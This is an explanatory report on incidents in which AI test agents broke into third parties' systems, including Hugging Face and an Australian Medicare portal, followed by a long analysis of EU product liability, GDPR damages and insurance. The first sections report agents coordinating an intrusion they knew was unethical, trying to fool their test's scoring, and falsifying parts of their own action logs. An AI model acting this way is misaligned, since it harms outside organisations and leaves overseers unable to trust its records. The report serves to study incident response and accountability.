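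An agent's own record may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified part of the record of its actions. The falsifications they saw were all small. The agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scoring, and the investigators found no case in which an agent's stated aim was to deceive people.

OpenAI gives a more reassuring account, reporting that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its scoring and monitoring systems finally received. The two findings may concern different sets of logs. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the scope of their work.

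The agent should not be the only source of evidence about its own conduct. Signed records from the system that received its requests are a useful check, because the agent cannot rewrite them from its side. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions on its own systems and could reconstruct the attack without help from OpenAI.

Hugging Face first tried to examine the log with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

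Hugging Face recommends having such a model ready before an incident. This is good advice for a technology company, but following it would be expensive for a valve supplier. Model providers could help smaller victims by approving incident responders in advance, and a vendor could offer to arrange this for its customers' suppliers.

### Who investigates the company in charge

Hugging Face knew what the agents had done on its systems, but only OpenAI had the record of their reasoning. This difference affected how each company interpreted the attack.

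Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical report, told *Fortune* (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. *Fortune* suggested that the models might not even have thought they were cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical and joined in anyway. Their evidence on this question is stronger because they could read the agents' reasoning, while an action log shows only what an agent did.

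Wijk and colleagues also disagree with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues think most were trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, and were less interested in stealing answers. This matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that wanted to deceive the scoring system.

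The outside investigation had clear strengths. The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. They stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

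But they had little time, and they looked mainly at the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the earlier incidents during training. They did not examine whether managers should have halted the tests in June, or whether OpenAI should have identified its agents sooner. The main evidence on those questions is OpenAI's own account, which it published while it was still reviewing how it had handled the warnings.

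METR has since called for fuller independent investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. That could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower first inquiry to publish the basic facts sooner.

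This proposal is sensible but leaves out the victim. An investigator who sees only the developer's records cannot tell how much damage the agents did elsewhere or when the victim could have been warned. For a serious incident, the investigator should have access to both companies' evidence and examine people's decisions as well as the agents' actions. Developers have little reason to volunteer for that, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

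Ordinary purchasing incidents do not justify such an inquiry. If the agent reads a few confidential prices, the vendor and supplier can exchange records and write a joint account. They should bring in an outsider if they disagree about the facts, or if the same fault could affect the vendor's other customers.

### When a testing firm runs the agent

Another kind of incident begins when a company or its contractor tests a model against a target meant to be imaginary, but the model reaches a real organisation instead. That organisation does not know about the test, so it may mistake the model for an ordinary attacker.

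Outside testers make it harder to decide who should respond. Dubach notes that OpenAI distinguished the attack on Hugging Face from incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular, a firm that tests AI models. This is not enough to establish who set the limits of those tests, who noticed a problem or who told anyone affected. It would be unfair to judge Irregular's conduct from the mention alone.

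The purchasing agent could cause the same kind of trouble on a small scale. Suppose the vendor that supplied the agent hires a testing firm, which invents a seller called Northgate Valves and gives it a web address that turns out to belong to a real company. The agent then starts sending orders to that company, which has never heard of the vendor or the testing firm.

The testing firm should be responsible for the test's boundaries, because it built the test and can check every address in it. The vendor should separately block the agent from reaching anything outside an agreed list, so that one typing mistake isn't enough to let it out. Both need to be able to stop the test immediately.

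Telling Northgate is more awkward because the testing firm works for the vendor and may hesitate to tell an outsider about its client's mistake. A confidentiality clause might also appear to forbid it. The contract should therefore allow whichever company notices the mistake first to warn anyone affected without the other's permission. If the vendor had to approve the warning, a busy or embarrassed manager could delay it for weeks.

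### Fixing more than the way in

After the alarm of 5 July, OpenAI removed a shared credential, blocked the weak points its staff had found and reported the software flaw to the product's maker. OpenAI made these reasonable repairs within two days. But the agents still had the same tasks and the same tendency to look for a way around their limits, and they found another flaw almost as soon as the tests resumed.

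OpenAI's later plan goes further, with changes to training, closer monitoring of the agents' reasoning, stronger isolation, and rules on who may pause work, notify victims and approve a restart. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a fairer test.

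Some repairs have to be made outside the AI system. Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses in its own data processing, and the software maker had to correct its product for all its customers. In the purchasing example, the supplier should fix the website that exposed its prices, even if the agent should not have searched for them. The vendor should still change the agent, because other suppliers' websites may have similar weaknesses.

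Nobody should restart the agent just because one company has finished its repairs. The supplier might close the gap on Monday and the vendor might change the agent on Thursday. While the agent is off, the manufacturer can keep buying through its staff. Before a restart, the vendor should show that the agent no longer behaves as it did during the incident, ideally in a test that includes a copy of the supplier's old website.

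### The two cases compared

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July 2026 | 19 June 2026, Australian time |
| Time to detection | Victim: at most five days. OpenAI: nine days to suspect its own agents | OpenAI: up to 54 days. The victim did not detect it |
| Time until OpenAI told the victim | Nine days | 83 days |
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face found the attack; evidence from both companies identified the source | OpenAI, in a review of old records |
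| Who investigated | Both companies with outside specialists; METR and Redwood staff examined the agents' behaviour | OpenAI, Services Australia and a government review |
| What remains disputed | The agents' motives, and how far they falsified records | How many other systems the agent entered, and whether anyone broke the law |

Detection made the biggest difference. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days and published what it knew, so OpenAI could compare that account with its own evidence. Services Australia noticed nothing, which left the timing entirely to OpenAI. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over several days, while a single agent briefly visited the Medicare portal and would have been harder to spot.

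Accounts differ on how many systems were affected in Australia. Antena 3 reports Services Australia and three other systems, while HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports three government websites in all. Some of the difference may come from whether the writers included sites that the agent visited only for public information.

### Model, configuration or division of duties

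People who have studied the attack on Hugging Face disagree about what kind of failure it was. OpenAI's summary calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks, which suggests that the fault lay in the models. The company found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour, which became more common as training went on. Wijk and colleagues' findings support this reading, since more than 90% of the agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in.

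Others point to how people had set up the systems. The attack passed through a customer's program running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's technical chief, who told Reuters that the customer had left the program open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's platform was not compromised. Modal has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's investigation supports its account.

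The design of the test also mattered a lot, according to OpenAI's own figures. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks on the agents' message board. OpenAI also found that models could become more than 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when it ran the test with the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT.

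These two explanations are compatible. An impossible task is harmless if the model stops trying, and a model that keeps trying does less damage if its tasks can be solved and its environment is secure. The ChatGPT comparison shows that configuration can suppress the behaviour, but the model may still have the tendency, so a customer who changes the instructions or the surrounding software might bring the behaviour back.

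A third explanation is that it was unclear who was supposed to do what. The people on call on 27 June could see that agents were misbehaving, but advised against stopping the test. Those who understood the agents' messages and those who ran the incident response do not seem to have shared what they knew. In the Medicare case, the security team found the break-in, but nobody made sure the victim heard about it promptly. OpenAI plans to specify who decides on pauses and notices, an implicit admission that this had not been clear enough.

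The last explanation, unclear duties, is the most useful for planning a response. The model's habits and the flaws in the test help explain how the agents got out, but not why the tests were running again on 7 July or why Australia waited 29 days for an email. Clearer duties could have changed both outcomes, even with the same model and test. But there is less evidence for this explanation than for the other two, because no outside investigator has examined OpenAI's decisions in as much detail as its agents' behaviour.

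### What Australia's inquiries have produced

Australia's government ordered a rapid review in September. On 10 November it published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Without the findings, outsiders can't see what the reviewers think went wrong, so it is difficult to judge whether the recommended changes fit the problem.

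The Australian government plans a new AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. It is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the break-in as minor, but Mint's *How Australia Plans To Regulate AI Amid Global Safety Concerns* reports that he called the late notice "unacceptable". The distinction is fair, because a company can be at fault for keeping quiet about an accident even when the accident was unforeseeable and not its fault.

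Whether OpenAI broke any existing law is unsettled. HeadTopics describes the agent as having accessed the data without breaking any current law, but also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation therefore does not show that there was no offence. Hugging Face, by contrast, went to law enforcement before it knew who had attacked it. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint.

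The recommendation most relevant to incident response is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Kwon told the parliamentary committee that OpenAI supports mandatory reporting. The length of the deadline is still unclear, but companies that meet it can expect some protection from penalties.

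That protection matters because OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its old records. If reporting leads only to punishment, developers are safer not searching. Anthropic told the same committee that it had checked hundreds of millions of records after the July attack and found no similar break-in at an Australian government service. A law that rewards prompt reports would encourage other developers to search their records too.

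The law also has to specify when the deadline starts. A 72-hour limit that began when OpenAI recorded the break-in would have brought the warning forward by about 26 days. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when the evidence was in OpenAI's records but nobody had found it. To shorten that period, the government would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they are running and to check that the monitoring works.

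## Compensating those harmed and dividing the cost

Stopping an agent and tracing the fault do not compensate the people it harmed. They still have to find a legally responsible company, obtain evidence, prove what caused the harm and collect the money. They may also want the company to correct the system.

The legal route to compensation depends on the kind of loss. Suppose the manufacturer makes home boilers, and its engineers specified steel valves because the water gets too hot for brass. The purchasing agent orders brass valves, nobody notices, and one bursts and burns a householder. Suppose the manufacturer also uses the agent to rank job applicants, and their CVs leak.

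| Who is harmed | Loss | Main route in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The householder | Injury and damage to the home | Product liability |
| An applicant whom the agent unfairly ranked last | A chance of a job | Discrimination law, if the ranking was discriminatory |
| An applicant whose CV leaked | Distress or fraud | The GDPR |
| The manufacturer, left with unusable valves | Money | Its contracts |

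### Four remedies and what blocks them

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts remedies in AI supply chains into four kinds. Recourse stops the harm, repair returns the harmed party to its earlier position, reparation compensates it, and prevention keeps the harm from occurring. For each remedy, the companies involved have to agree to it or be forced to accept it, and it has to be technically, legally and financially possible.

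In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses one company's model to transcribe doctors' notes into patients' records, and another company's model to estimate from those records the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update improves the transcription overall but makes it worse at recognising a few medical terms in certain accents. The sepsis model becomes less accurate, doctors respond less to some high-risk patients, and several hospitals drop the model. The sepsis model's maker may not know that the transcription model exists.

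| Market | Stopping the harm | Repair | Compensation | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company supplies the whole chain | The hospital cannot reject one part, and switching is expensive | Technically easiest, but the supplier sets the priorities | The supplier can blame the hospital's set-up | The supplier can test updates, but outsiders cannot check |
| One company supplies all the models, and another runs the records | The hospital may have to drop the whole bundle | The records company can see changes and help negotiate | The supplier has little competition and little reason to pay | The records company can watch for harmful updates if the others cooperate |
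| Many independent suppliers | Switching is easy, but a new sepsis model may use the same transcription | Companies may not know of one another | Refunds are likely, but a lawsuit needs a traceable cause | Shared standards are more likely |

Hopkins and colleagues reasoned from theory and did not measure how often hospitals or patients obtain any of these remedies. Their scheme is still useful for the purchasing agent, whose market has many vendors but few model developers and so combines the last two rows.

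### Finding a company to sue

The burned householder has the easiest claim of the four. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Liability does not depend on fault, so the householder does not have to show that anyone was careless. They have to prove a defect in the product, their own injury or loss, and a causal link between the two. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

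Software now counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The directive's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, include software that customers reach through the cloud and treat a provider under the AI Act as a manufacturer. Here, "producer" will mean the directive's manufacturer, to avoid confusion with the manufacturer in the purchasing example.

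The householder can claim from several kinds of business:

- The producer, including a company that puts its own brand on somebody else's product.
- The maker of a defective component that the producer built in or allowed others to add. A component can be a digital service that the product needs in order to work.
- The importer and the producer's authorised representative, if the producer is outside the EU. If there is neither, a company that stores and ships the product can be liable.
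- A distributor that fails, within a month of being asked, to identify its own supplier or a liable business in the EU. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces.

A company that only uses an AI system is not on the list. The manufacturer is liable to the householder because it produced the boiler, whatever software it used to buy the parts. The householder therefore needs to know only the name on the boiler, not that an agent was involved.

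The householder would find it harder to claim compensation from the agent's vendor. The agent is a product but not a component of the boiler, so the householder would have to show that the agent itself was unsafe and caused the burn. A court might consider the connection between the agent and the burn too remote. The valve supplier has a good defence if its brass valves were sound and the boiler's producer chose the wrong ones.

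The manufacturer would then pay and try to recover the money from the vendor. The directive allows a company that has paid to pursue others that are also liable under it, subject to national law. If the vendor is not liable to the householder, the manufacturer has to rely on its contract with the vendor. Any cap on the vendor's liability in that contract would limit what the manufacturer can recover, but it cannot reduce what the householder receives.

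### Obtaining evidence and proving the cause

An injured person rarely has access to a company's records. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its data and present them in an understandable form. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. Defendants can ask for the claimant's evidence too.

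The directive requires disclosure only between the two sides in the lawsuit, which is a weakness when another company holds the important record, as the vendor does in the boiler case. German courts will also be able to order suppliers and software companies outside the lawsuit to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). These third parties can still refuse to reveal trade secrets, so the householder might get the agent's purchase log but not the vendor's source code.

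Courts must also presume some facts in the claimant's favour, which the defendant can then try to disprove.

| What has happened or been shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant did not disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
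| The product was defective, and this damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both, depending on what the claimant showed to be likely |

The last presumption matters most for AI. According to the recitals, a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works, or why that makes the cause hard to prove. Missing records can also help the claimant, because a product that lacks legally required logging violates a mandatory rule.

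Producers can still escape liability if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under their control. This defence could matter for unexpected behaviour, but the recitals also state that a producer that designs a product able to develop such behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. Courts will have to reconcile the two. A vendor should not be able to succeed merely by showing that nobody predicted a particular mistake, because agents are widely known to make unpredictable ones.

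### Updates and modifications

A producer is generally not liable for a defect that arose after it sold the product, but this defence does not apply when the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the producer's control. A vendor that can still update an agent keeps that control, so it cannot avoid liability for a harmful update by arguing that the defect arose after the sale.

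A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original producer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a producer itself. Where product safety law sets no test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. For example, if the manufacturer connects the purchasing agent to its factory's boiler controls, an error that would previously have led only to a wrong order could now scald a worker. The manufacturer may then be liable as the agent's producer, but would have a defence if the harm came from a part of the agent that the modification had not affected.

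Modification may also bring older agents under the new law. The recitals treat a substantially modified product as new from the moment an update or learning changes it. A vendor that sold its agent in 2025 and gives it much riskier abilities in 2027 could therefore face the new rules.

The householder normally has three years to sue after learning, or being able to learn, of the damage, the defect and the liable company. The right to sue usually expires ten years after the product first reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification to the product starts a new expiry period.

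### Losses the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for work. A laptop used both at home and for work is covered, but files used for work are not.

The directive does not allow claims for purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination by themselves. It therefore doesn't help the rejected applicant, the applicant whose CV leaked or the manufacturer with unusable valves, though other laws may. Reed and colleagues cite a United Nations model law that would make a company responsible for its automated system's deals unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under that rule, the manufacturer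 would have to pay for the brass valves unless the supplier had reason to suspect a mistake.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. It would have applied to any kind of damage that national law compensates, including some financial losses. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

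Claimants can still sue under national fault rules, but no common EU rules help them with evidence or with proving causation. A person who loses money because an AI system wrongly refuses them credit may have to use records held by several companies to prove who was careless and how that carelessness led to the refusal. A rejected job applicant is somewhat better off, because EU discrimination law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, though those facts are hard to find.

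*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October 2026 EU lawmakers were divided over whether to revive AI liability rules. A Green member of the European Parliament compared the issue to a phone charger exploding in someone's house, which product liability law already covers. A better argument for new rules is that people can lose money or an opportunity without suffering physical damage.

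### Which countries are ready

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) found that, about two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Another 12 had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress.

Germany has since completed its law, which it published on 27 October. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline but had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

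A delay in putting a directive into national law can hurt claimants, because a directive alone does not create duties that one private party can enforce against another. Until a country acts, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and a person who loses out may have a claim against the state.

National versions of the directive will also differ, although it is supposed to produce uniform rules. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for presuming a defect when proof is difficult. The change helps claimants, but a defendant might argue that the directive does not permit it.

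The directive does not apply in Great Britain. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) expects the Commission's final report in late 2027, after which the government would decide whether to legislate.

### Two cases on who answers for an AI system

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known case on a company's responsibility for its chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It wrongly told him that he could apply after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. It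 awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada does not bind courts, but its reasoning is easy to defend. Air Canada had chosen to put the chatbot on its website, and Moffatt could not have known which company built it. The tribunal did not have to decide whether the airline could recover the compensation from a supplier.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the supplier's own liability. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in a federal court in California, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 the judge allowed much of the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent in the legal sense, because they had allegedly delegated screening out applicants to it. She rejected his argument that Workday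 was an employment agency.

In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminated, so the case established only that such a claim against a vendor can go forward. The court may have issued later orders.

Suing the vendor may be the only practical way to examine a system that many employers share. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that applicants cannot see the scoring methods or filters, and that employers often receive only summaries. Published audits may not help much either. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis of 116 audits filed under New York City's hiring law, which found widespread under-reporting, including missing demographic data.

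The agency theory fits a developer that sells a general-purpose model, without knowing that anyone uses it for hiring, less well than it fits a vendor whose software screens applicants for employers.

### A €400,000 data leak

Suppose the CVs of 800 applicants leak from the hiring tool, and a court awards each applicant €500, or €400,000 in total. The manufacturer is the controller of the data and the vendor is its processor. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can claim for financial loss and for harm such as distress, but they have to show that a breach of the GDPR caused it. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or went outside the controller's lawful instructions. A company is not liable if it proves it was not in any way responsible.

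If both companies are responsible, each is liable to the applicants for the full amount. The company that pays can then recover the other's share. Here the manufacturer, as deployer, pays all €400,000, and a court finds the vendor 75% responsible. The manufacturer can therefore recover €300,000 from the vendor.

Now suppose their contract limits the vendor's liability to €50,000. If the cap is enforceable and covers this claim, the manufacturer recovers only €50,000.

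| | No cap | €50,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants receive | €400,000 | €400,000 |
| Manufacturer recovers from the vendor | €300,000 | €50,000 |
| Manufacturer's final cost | €100,000 | €350,000 |
| Vendor's final cost | €300,000 | €50,000 |

The cap moves €250,000 of the cost to the manufacturer, which pays 87.5% of the compensation although it was 25% responsible for the leak. The cap may not be enforceable, since many legal systems do not allow limits on liability for deliberate wrongdoing, and some also prohibit them for gross negligence. A cap on claims "under this agreement" also might not cover a right to reimbursement that comes from the GDPR.

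The result could also depend on whom the applicants sue. If they sued the vendor, it would pay them €400,000 and recover €100,000 from the manufacturer. The cap would not limit what the vendor owed the applicants, so the vendor would bear the remaining €300,000 unless the manufacturer had promised to reimburse it for anything above the cap. A manufacturer that accepts a low cap should therefore check that the contract contains no such promise.

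### Full liability or a share each

The GDPR and the Product Liability Directive both impose joint liability, which lets a victim recover full compensation from any one liable company. The alternative is to make each company pay the victim only its own share. The two approaches give the same result when every company is easy to find and can pay. They differ most when one company is insolvent.

If the vendor in the data leak has gone bankrupt and left nothing, liability by share would give the applicants only the manufacturer's €100,000, or €125 each instead of €500. Joint liability would give them the full €400,000, and the manufacturer would have to absorb the vendor's €300,000 share. It is fairer for the manufacturer than for the applicants to bear that loss, because the manufacturer chose the vendor and could have checked its finances or required it to buy insurance, while the applicants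 had no say in the choice.

Companies with a small share of the responsibility and a lot of money can reasonably object that they may have to pay other companies' shares. Suppose a court finds the vendor 70% responsible, the manufacturer 25% and a large cloud host 5%. Applicants may prefer to sue the host because it can certainly pay. If the vendor is bankrupt and the manufacturer repays only its own 25%, the host is left paying €300,000 despite its 5% share. Facing that risk, hosts might charge more or refuse to serve small vendors.

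The companies that can still pay could instead divide the bankrupt company's share in proportion to their own. The manufacturer and host would split the vendor's €280,000 in the ratio 25 to 5, bringing the manufacturer's total to about €333,000 and the host's to about €67,000. The host would pay more than its 5% share but far less than €300,000, and the applicants would still receive everything they are owed.

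Joint liability with this kind of division is the better rule when the victims are individuals. Liability by share is easier to justify when the victim is another business that knew the companies involved, negotiated with them and could insure itself.

The Product Liability Directive makes one exception for small suppliers. A producer that builds a small software company's component into its product may agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from that company if the component proves defective. The injured person can still sue either company, so the waiver affects only how the companies divide the cost. The waiver protects small software firms from a claim that could bankrupt them, but it weakens their incentive to find defects.

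### What insurers cover

Insurance can pay a victim even when the responsible company could not, but an ordinary policy may not cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude some or all generative AI claims from general liability cover. The manufacturer has to check whether its policy includes one. A cyber policy might cover the leaked CVs but not the householder's burns, while a product liability policy might do the reverse.

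Insurers have good reason to be cautious about shared models. Car accidents mostly happen independently, so an insurer can predict roughly how many customers will claim each year. A faulty update to a widely used model could produce thousands of claims in the same week.

Specialist insurance has begun to fill part of the gap. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the insurance firm Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer must know how well the tool performed at the start, so the buyer may have to let the insurer test it.

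Some insurers also want certification. AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents, combines an audit of a company's controls with repeated technical tests, and its creator uses the results to arrange insurance. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how an organisation manages AI, so it is weaker evidence that a particular agent works. Either certificate can become outdated after the developer changes the model, so the insurance policy should specify which changes the insured company must report.

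Liability caps also affect insurance. An insurer that pays a claim usually takes over its customer's right to recover money from others. If the manufacturer has accepted a €50,000 cap, its insurer can normally recover no more than that from the vendor. The manufacturer should tell the insurer about the cap before buying the policy, because it may affect the price.

Compulsory insurance would protect victims when the company that owes them compensation is insolvent. According to A&O Shearman, Germany's parliament has made a non-binding request that the government consider such insurance for the EU representatives of foreign producers, along with a privately funded compensation fund. Requiring insurance for every AI product would be premature while insurers have so few past claims to base prices on, but it is easier to justify for products that can injure people.

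### Getting the system corrected

A company can compensate one victim without fixing the fault. The Product Liability Directive gives the householder a right to compensation, but no right to have the purchasing agent fixed. If the manufacturer corrects its own orders without telling the vendor, other customers' agents may keep buying the wrong valves.

A settlement can make this worse if it requires everyone to keep the facts secret. The directive requires EU countries to publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts in cases brought under it, but not settlements or lower-court decisions. The parties could agree to keep the amount confidential while allowing the vendor to correct the fault and warn its other customers.

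A published judgment could make later claims easier. The recitals allow a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts apply this to software, proof of a defect in one copy of an agent could help everyone harmed by the same version. Claimants can also act together, since every EU country must now have a procedure for collective consumer claims, as Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes. Collective claims give a vendor more reason to correct a fault that harms each person only slightly.
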